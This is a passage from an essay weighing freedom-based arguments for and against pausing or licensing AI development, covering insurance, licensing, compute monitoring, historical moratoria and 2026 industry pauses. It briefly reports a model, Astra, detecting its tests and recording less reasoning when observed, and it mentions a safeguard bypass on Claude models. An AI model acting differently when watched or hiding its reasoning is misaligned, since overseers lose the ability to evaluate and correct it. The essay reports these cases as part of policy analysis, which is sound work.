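Rights-based views do offer such a rule. *The technology of liberalism*, an essay on the choice between building for freedom and building for control, describes liberalism as giving everyone a boundary that others can't violate, such as one around their body and property, and accepting whatever happens within those limits. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defense of this position in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that rights limit what anyone may do and are not a quantity to maximize. On this view, a sheriff may not punish an innocent man to calm a mob, even if the mob would otherwise violate the rights of many more people. Each person has only one life, and benefits to others don't compensate for sacrificing it.

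Schmidt sets libertarian theories of rights aside, so his two predictions don't address Nozick's view. On that view, if a developer has a right to train an AI system on chips she owns, a government may not stop her merely because doing so will make people freer in 2200. Nozick left open whether rights might be overridden to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror". More importantly, he didn't think that people have an unlimited right to endanger others. He would let a community ban some risky activities if it compensated the people disadvantaged by the ban. For example, a man forbidden to drive because of his epilepsy could claim the cost of taxis.

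Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who posted as So8res (2023), in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, went further and argued that a strict libertarian can oppose reckless AI development without making any exception to his principles. His argument runs as follows:

1. A factory owner who fills his neighbor's air with lead dust should pay for the damage.
2. If the damage might exceed what he owns, he should carry insurance. A hundred people who each have a 1 percent chance of causing damage worth ten times their wealth can cover one another by each contributing a tenth of it.
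3. Someone who keeps the profits of a gamble and leaves others to bear the losses is in effect stealing from them.
4. AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives, so they should pay or stop.

Ordinary insurance cannot discourage developers from risking the end of the world. LawAI, a legal research organization, describes how insurers act as private regulators. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor driving because they have to pay for accidents. But no insurer would have to pay after the end of the world, so insurers would sell a policy against it for almost nothing. Soares therefore wants developers to pay everyone they endanger in advance. He compares this to the payment a strict libertarian might demand for the tiny risk that planes overhead pose to people on the ground.

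The price depends almost entirely on the estimate of the risk. A commenter on *Apocalypse insurance* calculated a price of about $100 billion a year, using a superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 percent chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 and valuing the world at 20 years of its economic output. At a 10 percent risk, the same calculation gives about $2.6 trillion a year. The commenter left out the value of human lives. Soares would charge for the loss of everything humanity might achieve in the universe, which no company could pay.

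A strict libertarian can still reject the argument's last step. The economist Murray Rothbard held that people may use force only against a threat that is palpable, immediate and direct, and a training run that might lead to disaster years later is none of these. Many philosophers accept a right not to be put at risk, but *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) reports that they run into "notorious puzzles" when they try to say what it involves. If every risk violated this right, nobody could drive a car. The paper distinguishes how probable a harm is from whether it would normally happen. This matters for AI because two people might agree on a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, yet one might regard it as the ordinary result of building minds nobody understands while the other thinks it would take an extraordinary series of failures.

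The insurance argument also covers only some of the ways to lose the freedom to innovate. It applies to a company whose product might kill people, and perhaps to one whose product might help someone seize power, but not to a gradual loss of influence through voluntary trades. Another commenter warned that people would lose even their shares in AI companies this way, for example by accepting very persuasive AI-written offers to buy them out. No step would have to violate anyone's rights, so a strict libertarian would have no complaint. And although Soares would base the premiums on what could be lost in the distant future, the money would go to people alive today. His argument therefore supports restrictions to protect the living, and future people benefit only as a side effect.

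Soares wants governments to enforce a worldwide shutdown, but he regards this as a last resort. He would prefer a world in which developers had to pay or lose the right to trade with anyone else, but he doubts that people could organize such a system in the world as it is.

### Three restrictions

A license for the largest training runs is the easiest of these measures to defend. Before training a system above a certain size, a developer would have to show that the system meets safety standards and that the developer can pay for accidents. The rule applies only to the few organizations that create the danger, so it fits Soares's reasoning well, and Nozick could accept it if the danger were serious enough. Rothbard would reject it because the government would be stopping people who had not yet threatened anyone. The public would lose few options beyond the products that an unlicensed developer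 might have built.

The license might not stay narrow. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $100,000 in twenty years. A fixed computing threshold would by then cover university departments and small firms, even though no legislator had voted to include them. General Convergence suggests the threshold should rise as computing gets cheaper. Risk Convergence suggests the opposite if the systems remain as dangerous, because more people will be able to build them.

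A ban on publishing certain research restricts many more people. It takes options away from the author and everyone who would have read the work, including those who might have used it to build defenses. Free discussion is also one of Schmidt's main reasons for expecting free societies to improve over time. If officials can suppress the evidence about a danger, outsiders can't easily tell when the danger has passed and the ban should end.

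The insurance argument also gives less support here. Unlike lead dust, which poisons whoever breathes it, a paper does harm only if a reader misuses it, and libertarians usually blame the reader. The best case for a ban is that a government can release a paper it has held back for five years, but nobody can withdraw one that thousands of people have copied. That justifies delaying detailed instructions for something that would let a single reader kill millions. It doesn't justify suppressing a general result about how AI systems learn, which has many harmless uses and which other researchers would probably soon discover anyway.

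Monitoring all computing would be the most severe of the three, but this is hard to explain if freedom means having open options. A person whose computer reports everything to the government can still run any program she likes, so she loses no option until somebody intervenes. Philosophers in the republican tradition, whose theories Schmidt leaves out, would say she is already unfree because she depends on the goodwill of whoever is watching. Ferretti's claim leads to a similar conclusion without changing the definition of freedom. If the authorities might stop her at any time, each of her plans is less likely to succeed. The people who run the monitoring have therefore made her less free, by the same reasoning that applies to a reckless AI developer.

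Soares's demand for payment does not justify monitoring people who endanger nobody. If one computer owner in a million is planning something dangerous, a government that monitors everyone watches 999,999 innocent people for each guilty one. General Convergence also applies most strongly here, because monitoring would create the record of everything people do with their computers that a future dictator would need to find his opponents. In the earlier comparison, *s* is large, and *q* may be too, because the people best placed to demand an end to the monitoring would have to organize while being monitored.

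The size of *r* depends on what it takes to build a dangerous system. If it takes a warehouse of specialized chips, governments can inspect the warehouses and leave everyone else's computers alone, so general monitoring adds little safety. If an ordinary laptop were enough, inspecting warehouses would be useless and Risk Convergence might support monitoring everyone. A defender of rights could then appeal to Nozick's exception for catastrophe, or accept the danger in order to leave innocent people alone.

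## Whether temporary restrictions end

Even a mild restriction can do more harm than good if it is likely to become permanent, so the argument depends heavily on *q*, the chance that the restriction never ends. Its fifth premise is that this chance is small. Critics attack this premise more than any other, and they can point to temporary measures that lasted for decades.

### How a restriction outlives its purpose

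Almost any restriction benefits some people. Officials who enforce it get budgets and careers, and firms that already have licenses face fewer newcomers. Many who would gain from repeal don't know it, because the companies they would have founded or worked for don't exist. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* (2026) raises this worry about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called in September 2026 for slower AI development. The column welcomes his appeal but objects that the companies would probably run the body that set the standards. If that body also decided when the slowdown ended, its members would be deciding when they had to face new competitors. But AI companies have raised enormous sums on the promise of better models, so most would probably want a long pause to end.

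Officials also expect more blame for lifting a restriction than for keeping it. Suppose that lifting a pause would give the public 100 units of benefit, with a 1 percent chance of a disaster that does 2,000 units of harm. The expected harm is only 20 units, so officials should lift the pause. But the benefits go to millions of people who won't know whom to thank, while everyone will remember who signed the order if there is a disaster. An official who expects 1 unit of credit for the benefits and 500 units of blame for a disaster expects to lose about 4 units by signing, and almost nothing by asking for another year of study.

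An exit condition is supposed to prevent such delays, but it works only if somebody can tell when it has been met. Safety is much harder to check than a date, as the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023, because the main fear is that an AI system will hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. He doubted that developers could prove a system safe within decades, or perhaps even centuries. Recent tests give his worry some support. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under a law that required the testers' approval, the company would have had to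 wait.

The economist Robin Hanson (2026), in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, considers the word "pause" misleading because rules that last for as long as regulators express concern could last a very long time. He sees little sign that anyone is close to a dramatic improvement in controlling AI. He also argues that learning to control AI depends on trial and error, and that during a pause there would be no powerful AI systems to learn from. A commenter replied that developers may not need brilliant new insights, because haste keeps them from properly using the safety methods they already have, and attributed nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to foolish mistakes. If that is right, governments could set a more modest condition for ending a pause, such as evidence that developers have applied known methods carefully, which inspectors could check. Researchers could also keep studying today's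 models during a pause on more powerful ones, though they would learn less if the next generation turned out to be very different.

### The ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of why emergency powers last. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he compared the growth of American government to a ratchet. The government takes on new powers during a war or depression and afterwards gives up some of them, but not enough to return to where it would have been without the crisis. Agencies and interest groups defend what they have gained, and the public has grown used to powers it would once have resisted. Higgs thought this change in people's beliefs was especially important.

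Old powers also make it easier to act in the next crisis. Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks in March 1933 under a law that Congress had passed for the First World War.

Some controls end despite the ratchet. The American government stopped rationing gasoline in August 1945, but employers still withhold income tax from wages, as they have since 1943. Drivers noticed rationing every day and knew that it was for the war. Withholding is convenient for the government, and most workers hardly think about it. People would hardly notice a pause on training more powerful AI either, since they could keep using the systems they already have. That would make a pause easier to accept, but fewer people would demand its end.

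Much depends on whether the pressure to end a restriction fades over time. Suppose lawmakers review a pause at regular intervals and have a 10 percent chance of ending it each time. It is then practically certain to end at some point, and it has only about one chance in 200 of surviving 50 reviews. But suppose instead that the chance is 50 percent at the first review and halves at each later one, because the agency grows and people adapt. The chance that the pause never ends is then

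(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × …,

or about 29 percent. This is the same calculation as MacAskill's escape velocity for dictators. The pause in the second example is more likely to end at the first review than the pause in the first example, but it is also far more likely to become permanent.

### Three routes to an indefinite pause

Barnett described three ways in which governments could stop AI development indefinitely. They could openly ban it, out of the kind of fear that led many to ban human cloning. They could adopt a temporary pause and keep extending it. Or they could set such strict requirements that development remained legal but nobody could afford to do it. He put the chance of some such outcome at between 10 and 50 percent, counting legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. This is not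 an estimate of *q*, because it includes bans that nobody called temporary and he didn't assume that the restrictions would last forever.

A pause could be hard to end partly because the overhang grows as the pause continues. Suppose the price of computing halves every two and a half years. A developer with the same budget could then buy 4 times as much computing after a five-year pause, 16 times after ten years, and 256 times after twenty. A government too frightened to allow a fourfold jump would be even less willing to allow a larger one. Barnett therefore thought governments might repeatedly extend a long pause, or lift it only very slowly.

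Lifting the restriction slowly would be a sensible way to avoid a jump. Governments could permit somewhat larger training runs every few months and stop if something went wrong. But each increase would require another decision, which officials could postpone.

The history of nuclear testing includes a jump of this kind. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in November 1958. The Soviet Union started again on September 1, 1961, and on October 30 it exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested. Two years later, the three countries agreed to a treaty with no end date that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Barnett counts the 1958 moratorium as one that later became an indefinite ban, which is fair, but the moratorium had collapsed before the treaty.

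Barnett also warned that people with other motives, such as workers who fear for their jobs, could take over a pause. If a campaigner persuades a government to stop AI development for five years because of the danger, she can't prevent other groups from lobbying for another ten.

But he thought a long pause would be very hard to enforce. Any country that broke the agreement could become extremely rich, and governments have been unable to stop even tax havens. Technical progress would make enforcement harder. He cited estimates that the price of computing halves every two or three years, so even if an international ban on chip production made chips 11 times as expensive, their price would return to its old level in seven to ten years. He also cited an estimate that the computing needed for a given performance in computer vision halved every nine months, a 10,000-fold reduction in a decade.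 He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

So Barnett feared both that a pause would never end and that it couldn't last. These fears are compatible, because a pause without harsh enforcement might collapse, and an authority able to prevent that might refuse to give up its powers. Premise 5 holds only if a government is both strong enough to maintain a pause and willing to end it.

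Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it hard to understand the fear that a pause would never end. She compares people who have this fear to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people won't forget about it, and she sees no reason to think that our generation is so much better at making decisions than later ones. This is a good answer to the worry that people would lose interest, but none of the mechanisms described above requires people to forget about AI. A later generation could want AI very much and still be restricted by an agency, laws and a surveillance system that an earlier generation had built.

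Developers might also be unable to resume after regaining permission. The forum writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that recent progress has depended on huge investment that would be difficult to restart. On this view, a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long slump in funding, and leave only the gradual improvement of chips to drive progress. But investors eventually returned after the AI winters that began in the 1970s and late 1980s, so this is a better reason to expect a long delay than a permanent loss.

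### Rules that have to grow

Hanson argues that regulators would have to keep extending their powers to maintain the same level of control. He estimates that the cost of answering a fixed set of hard questions with AI has fallen about tenfold a year over the last four years, though it could be anywhere from threefold to thirtyfold. In the earlier example of a fixed licensing threshold, costs took twenty years to fall a thousandfold. At Hanson's middle rate that fall would take three years, at his lowest a little over six, and at his highest about two.

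Regulators might start with a few companies in the United States and China, but they would soon have to watch many more firms and countries, and eventually ordinary chips as well as specialized ones. No clear line separates AI from other software. Hanson notes that agencies often expand even when technology and public opinion stay the same, and fears an AI agency could end up controlling most computer hardware and software.

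Governments could instead restrict only the most powerful systems at any time, so that restrictions on a given level of power would lift as more powerful systems appeared. But if the rules slowed the leading developers, more and more others would catch up, and the rules would apply to them too. Hanson thinks this approach would in effect require a world government.

His estimate comes from years in which companies spent heavily on making AI cheaper. A pause that stopped much of this work would slow the fall in costs, but costs would probably still fall, because small teams can find more efficient methods and chips have many other uses.

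In *This time is always different* (2026), Hanson writes that opponents of big changes have often blocked them in some region for a time, and that on average this has gone quite badly for those regions. Outside forces later removed some of these barriers. But he says we have never seen a committee with the power to block a change until it seemed good and then allow it.

A regulator can approve applications regularly for decades and still keep the power to refuse them. The US Food and Drug Administration approves dozens of new drugs in a typical year, but it keeps each one off the market until it is satisfied with the evidence, and a company still has to apply for its next drug. If an AI agency worked the same way, developers would get many of their projects approved but would never regain the freedom to start one without permission.

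The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a body that polices technology will favor stagnation, because a static society is easier to control. New inventions make some people rich enough to challenge those in power, and they give everyone ways to communicate or hide that the monitors don't yet understand. Officials might therefore become less willing to approve anything, and an agency that started by blocking inventions that threaten the public might later block those that threaten only the agency.

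This reasoning resembles Schmidt's doubts about an "autocratic detour", and it applies best to an authority without rivals, since one with rivals would fall behind if it stagnated. Tabarrok also argues that governments will gladly accept long-term risks to the whole world for short-term national benefits. They strictly regulated civilian nuclear technology while racing to build nuclear weapons. If they treated AI the same way, a pause could continue indefinitely for private inventors while armies ignored it from the start.

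### Five earlier restrictions

Scientists and governments have restricted technologies many times, with very different results. The five restrictions below offer some evidence about what ends a restriction, though not all of them began as temporary measures.

| Restriction | Stated exit condition | Who gained from ending it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant-DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or a way to contain them | The scientists who had called for it | Ended after about seven months, with safety guidelines in its place |
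| US export controls on encryption | None | Software companies, banks and online shops | Much looser after 1996 and 2000 |
| US pause on gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | A new policy for reviewing the research | A small group of virologists | Ended in December 2017, but a similar suspension began in May 2025 |
| Germany's nuclear moratorium, 2011 | Three months | Reactor owners | Became a complete phase-out, which finished in 2023 |
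| US reactor licensing | None | Utilities and reactor builders | Stricter for decades, with very little construction |

The recombinant-DNA moratorium is the best example for supporters of premise 5. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms until researchers understood the hazards better or could keep the new molecules from spreading. They also called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The scientists there agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead with precautions suited to the risk. The National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and started to relax them in 1978, as experience revealed no special danger. This also looks like a committee waiting for evidence and then giving permission, but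 the people who imposed the moratorium wanted to do the experiments themselves, so they had a strong reason to end it.

The American government lifted most of its export controls on encryption, although nobody had promised that it would. For years it had treated encryption software as a weapon and generally let companies export it only with short keys, typically 40 bits long. Americans could buy software with 128-bit keys, which are far harder to break. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a 40-bit key in eight days. Foreign companies could sell stronger products, so American companies lost business and the controls did less and less to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands. In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption off the list of weapons. From January 2000 companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review, though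 some controls remain.

Virologists had much less influence than software companies. In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, while officials worked on a policy for judging such experiments. The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department had a review process ready. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, many people suspected that a laboratory accident had caused it. In May 2025 President Trump again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy, which his order gave them 120 days to do.

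Germany's moratorium had the clearest exit condition of the five, a fixed end date. On March 14, 2011, three days after the Fukushima accident began, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a recent decision to let German reactors run longer. The authorities shut the seven oldest for three months of safety checks, and those reactors never restarted. On June 30 parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023 after a short extension. In 2013 a court ruled that the order to shut one of the plants had been unlawful, but by then the phase-out was law. The moratorium ended on schedule, but parliament replaced it with a stricter policy. Many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades, and an earlier government had passed a phase-out in 2002, so the moratorium mainly gave them a chance to return to a policy they preferred.

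American reactor licensing contributed to a decades-long slowdown in construction, although it was never a pause. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974 to separate safety from the promotion of nuclear power. People could therefore blame its staff for an accident, but hardly for a plant that was never built. In 1973 the commission's predecessor expected nuclear power to supply about 56 percent of American electricity by 2000, but the share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s. No reactor on which construction began after 1978 entered service until 2023. Regulation was only part of the reason. Interest rates were high, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island frightened the public. In 2024 Congress told the commission to become more efficient, and in 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide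 on licenses faster, so even these restrictions may not be permanent.

Reactor licensing also counts against Barnett's prediction of a police state. American companies almost stopped building reactors without anyone monitoring the whole population, and people in other industries kept inventing. A lasting restriction on AI could turn out the same way if training powerful systems continued to require large, visible data centers. Losing AI development alone would be a smaller loss than a general end to innovation, though perhaps not much smaller if most other research came to depend on AI.

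### Why these cases are not a fair sample

Two of the five restrictions ended or became much looser, two lasted or grew, and one ended and came back. These cases are famous because they support one side or the other in arguments about regulation. A moratorium that expired after a year, as everyone had expected, is less likely to be remembered. The five cases therefore don't establish that a pause on AI has about a 40 percent chance of ending.

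There is also a bias in the other direction, because people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but mostly forget the technologies that nobody built. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas makes this point in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) and lists many technologies that governments delayed or abandoned, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries started or considered. He also describes how people in England neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The belief presumably lasted because hardly anyone stood to gain enough from sawmills to check the law.

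Maas uses these examples to show that restraint is possible, but they also give innovators reason to worry that it might not end. However, he notes that some of the abandoned technologies took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way. AI is already profitable, so many people would notice that they were losing money during a pause. That makes a pause harder to start and probably easier to end.

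The cases also differ from a worldwide AI pause because each covered only part of the world. Germans could see that France still ran reactors, and American software companies could see their foreign competitors winning customers. If every country paused AI at once, nobody could see what the world was missing. Critics would have to argue from predictions, which supporters could counter with their own.

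### The pauses of 2026

The United States has already imposed one restriction on advanced AI and lifted it. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and suspended foreign nationals' access to them. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic believed the concern was a way to bypass safeguards limiting Fable's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and disabled both models for all its customers. On June 30, it announced that the department had lifted the controls (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who cited a review of the diversion risk the models "now" presented. Bove (2026),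 in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

These controls ended quickly because a single department could withdraw them and because Anthropic lost business every day they lasted. They also had little benefit. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026) repeats Anthropic's point that people could already reproduce the same weakness in rival systems. On the livestream where Shapira welcomed the controls, Prakash Narayanan warned that such unstructured regulation looked selective and almost vengeful. When officials have that much discretion, developers can get a restriction lifted in less than three weeks, but they can't be sure that it won't return. The controls applied to finished models, whereas a pause would stop companies from developing new ones.

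AI companies have also paused some of their own work. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks in August. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On August 31, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) counts this as the second such pause since July. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It is unclear whether that pause has ended. Outsiders cannot independently tell when OpenAI has met this condition, because it depends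 on the company's own confidence.

Short pauses like the one in August offer little evidence for premise 5 when the restriction is a law. The company that starts a voluntary pause can end it the next morning, without a vote or a new agency. It also has an incentive to do so because, as Rodriguez points out, its rivals can use each week of delay to release better models and attract customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 so that it could relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

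If a law stopped all the leading companies at once, each would still lose the profits it might have made from better models, but none would lose ground to another by waiting. This is why many people want a law, since voluntary pauses are too short to do much good. It also means that a law would weaken the main pressure that has ended voluntary pauses.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop its research on more capable systems, move its staff to alignment and products, and start training again if its example doesn't persuade others to pause. The pause would be short if nobody followed, but if others did, the original exit condition would no longer apply, and the companies or their governments would have to agree on a new one. Irving admits that a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing others,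 and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

Others worry instead that a pause would end too soon. A speaker in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* thinks that a pause or regulation is unlikely to last and would create destructive incentives. *AI pause the case for ASAP* describes as questionable the common belief that campaigners have a limited amount of "pausing credit", enough for perhaps a few months, and should save it for when the danger is greatest. If that belief were true, premise 5 would be safe, but restrictions might end long before they did any good.

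### Which restrictions are likely to end

In the five earlier cases, the stated exit condition was a poor guide to whether a restriction would end. Germany's moratorium had a definite end date but became permanent, while the encryption controls had no exit condition but became much looser. A better guide is whether the people who lose from a restriction know it and have enough influence to change it. The DNA researchers could end their own moratorium, and American software companies could lobby the government. Germany's reactor owners lost a great deal of money, but voters were against them.

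Officials can also end a restriction more easily when they have a milder rule ready to replace it. The DNA researchers moved from a moratorium to safety guidelines, and reviews replaced the encryption controls and the first gain-of-function pause. An official who replaces a pause with a review can claim to have kept the public safe, and so has less reason to fear blame. But innovators then get back only part of the freedom they had before, much as Higgs would have predicted. There are few precedents for expecting an AI pause to end with a full return to permissionless innovation.

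Exit conditions are more useful when people can gather the required evidence while the restriction is in force. DNA researchers could do low-risk experiments in secure laboratories and learn whether the more dangerous ones were likely to cause trouble. For AI, this is a reason to let researchers test somewhat more capable systems under supervision rather than ban everything until somebody proves it is safe. An automatic end date (a sunset clause) can also help, because the pause then ends unless officials act, but it won't do much if the public is still as frightened of AI as Germans were of nuclear power in 2011.

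The overhang gives governments less reason to extend a pause if there is no large stock of training chips ready to use when it ends. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (2026) describes a proposal from more than two dozen researchers for a pause of perhaps ten years that would avoid such a stock. Manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train leading models to making chips that can only run existing ones. After the pause they would have to start making training chips again, so computing power for training would return gradually. Better methods could still accumulate during the pause. Some versions of the new chips would also run only approved models. If those chips were still in use after the pause, whoever approved the models would keep considerable power over what people could do with AI.

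Outside pressure is the hardest of these conditions to arrange for a worldwide pause. Foreign competitors made the encryption controls look pointless, and rivals push AI companies to cut their own pauses short. A treaty covering every leading country would, by design, remove most of that pressure. To replace it, several governments would each have to expect large gains from ending the pause, and each would need the right to leave if the others kept extending it without good evidence.

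## Whether delay lowers the risk, and by how much it must

A restriction could end on schedule and still fail if AI were just as dangerous afterwards. The argument's sixth premise is that restrictions would improve the odds of lasting freedom by enough to outweigh their drawbacks. Waiting makes AI safer only if people use the time well, so a defender of this premise has to explain how people would use it and how much that would help.

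### What people would do with the time

During a delay, researchers could improve alignment, and others could build defenses against weapons that AI might help design. Governments could decide who may command powerful AI systems and learn to check one another's compliance. Nobody knows how quickly this work would reduce the danger.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this gap for alignment research. The model distinguishes state risk, which builds up with every month that a dangerous system is in use, from step risk, which comes with each advance to a more capable system, however quickly developers make it. If people learn nothing during a slowdown, the total risk rises, because developers take the same steps and spend longer on each one. A slowdown helps only if safety knowledge grows enough in the meantime.

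Gan takes the model's main figures from an example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, AI needs 18 months at full speed to get from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, and there is a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control on the way. Limits on the risk each company may take would cut that chance to about 40 percent. Gan treats these limits as a 12-month pause at the start. To match these figures, the model must assume that each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, even though laboratories spend only 5 percent of their computing power on it.

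Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap the danger at just under 5 percent a month and to limit the delay to 12 months. Without any safety work, the final system's danwould be about 57 times the cap. Even if laboratories spent all their computing power on safety, they would need at least 17.2 of their 30 available months to learn enough. The regulator therefore can't keep both promises if safety research is less than about 57 percent as productive as the example implies. One of Gan's policies, in which laboratories spend a year on safety before they develop anything more capable, keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive. At that level, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

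Gan doesn't present these numbers as estimates, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5 to 10 percent. But Gan's numbers show that a year of delay could be very valuable or nearly useless, depending on a quantity nobody has measured.

### Why a pause might backfire

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would make safety research worse. Like Hanson, she held that researchers learn to control AI by trial and error, and a pause would confine them to systems that she thought people could already align fairly well. She pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general AI to study and so produced mostly theory, which she thought helped very little and was sometimes misleading. She also thought alignment research would struggle if other AI research stopped, since some methods, such as training a model on human ratings,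 make it both better behaved and more useful.

This comparison is weaker now than when she made it. GPT-4 was the most capable model in 2023, and researchers in a pause that began today could study far more capable systems. Astra's ability to detect tests gives them plenty to investigate and makes it harder to believe that alignment is going well.

She was also optimistic about AI without a pause. Developers can read and change every number inside an AI system, which nobody can do with a human brain, and she expected training to remove any secret plan to harm people. Critics answered that a system might behave well in training and differently elsewhere, and that nobody can yet tell by looking inside it whether it will. A reader who shares her optimism has little reason to want a delay, even one that doesn't backfire.

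Belrose's other main objection is that careful developers would lose their lead. She expected any realistic pause to leave out some countries. Researchers who cared least about safety would join laboratories there, perhaps remotely, and illegal laboratories would rent foreign chips. Losing the lead can outweigh real progress on safety. Suppose a careful developer has a 90 percent chance of building superintelligence first and would run a 10 percent risk of disaster, while a careless one has the remaining 10 percent chance and would run a 30 percent risk. The overall risk is 12 percent. If a pause halves the careful developer's risk but cuts its chance of being first to 60 percent, the overall risk rises to 15 percent.

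A pause that covered every country would avoid this problem, but Belrose, like Barnett, feared that enforcing it would lead to global tyranny. Rival governments have signed arms treaties without creating a world government, so perhaps they could do the same for AI. Belrose anticipated this argument and said that AI is worth far more to an army than chemical weapons are, so governments would have much stronger reasons to cheat.

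*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If it exempts national security, work may move from companies to armies, with less public oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup. For someone who wants to protect freedom, a pause with that exemption could be worse than no pause.

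### The overhang

Belrose also feared that the chips and methods that build up during a pause would turn a gradual transition into a sudden one when the pause ended, leaving less time to notice and correct mistakes. If she is right, a pause could cause the hard takeoff that worried Vinge.

If governments lift the pause gradually, the jump is smaller, but development still goes faster than it would have without a pause. In the earlier example, the price of computing halves every two and a half years, so a ten-year pause creates a 16-fold backlog. If governments release that backlog evenly over the next five years, while the price of computing falls by another factor of four, the computing power that a developer is allowed to buy with a fixed budget grows 64-fold. It doubles every ten months instead of every thirty.

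However, cheaper computing can also make a delay safer. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory's computing power quadruples in a year. After waiting that year, the laboratory can follow its original development path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. The overhang is dangerous only if developers use it to go faster. A regulator could forbid that, but would then have to keep restricting developers after the pause officially ended.

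Better methods are harder to control than chips because a researcher can write them down in a notebook. In the most extreme case Bostrom mentions, a pause lasts until dangerous systems can run on consumer hardware and nobody can control them any longer.

### Whether faster progress finds the antidotes

Maxwell Tabarrok argues that slowing technology down can be dangerous. He starts from Bostrom's comparison of inventing to drawing balls from an urn, but points out that one invention can make another harmless. For example, cheap, effective vaccines would protect people from an engineered virus. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, and a civilization that had invented everything would be safe, the risk depends only on the order in which inventions are discovered.

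Tabarrok concludes that an antidote is more likely to appear before the danger or together with it if many people work in many fields at once, and that faster research shortens the wait for the antidote if the danger comes first. If a dangerous invention brings a 5 percent chance of ruin each year and its antidote arrives ten years later, civilization has about a 60 percent chance of surviving the wait. If research goes twice as fast, the wait falls to five years and the chance of survival rises to about 77 percent.

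Working in many fields at once adds much less. If people draw one ball at a time from an urn of 20 inventions that contains one deadly danger and its only antidote, the antidote has a 50 percent chance of coming before the danger. If they draw two at a time, the chance that it comes before or with the danger is still only about 53 percent. Most of the benefit of speed therefore comes from shortening the wait for the antidote, which helps only if people can survive for a while without it. In Gan's terms, speed reduces state risk but not step risk, so hurrying toward the next invention doesn't help if the dangerous moment is when somebody first switches on a new system.

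Some dangers may also have no antidote. Tabarrok is almost certain that every danger has one, because useful inventions outnumber dangerous ones by perhaps 500 million to one. But even that many useful inventions might not include one that stops a particular weapon, because inventions can be useful for unrelated purposes.

The argument is weakest for permanent losses of freedom, because no later invention will help people who are extinct. Tabarrok's own reasons for expecting a powerful regulator to favor stagnation apply even more strongly to a permanent dictator, who would forbid any invention that might remove him. People therefore need the antidotes to lock-in before it happens.

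His reasoning is much stronger for dangers that people can survive, where it is a good objection to broad restrictions. A rule aimed at dangerous work often stops protective work too. For example, a ban on enriching uranium with lasers would stop companies that make reactor fuel, while governments that want bombs would ignore it. A pause on all advanced AI would have the same drawback.

### A break-even calculation

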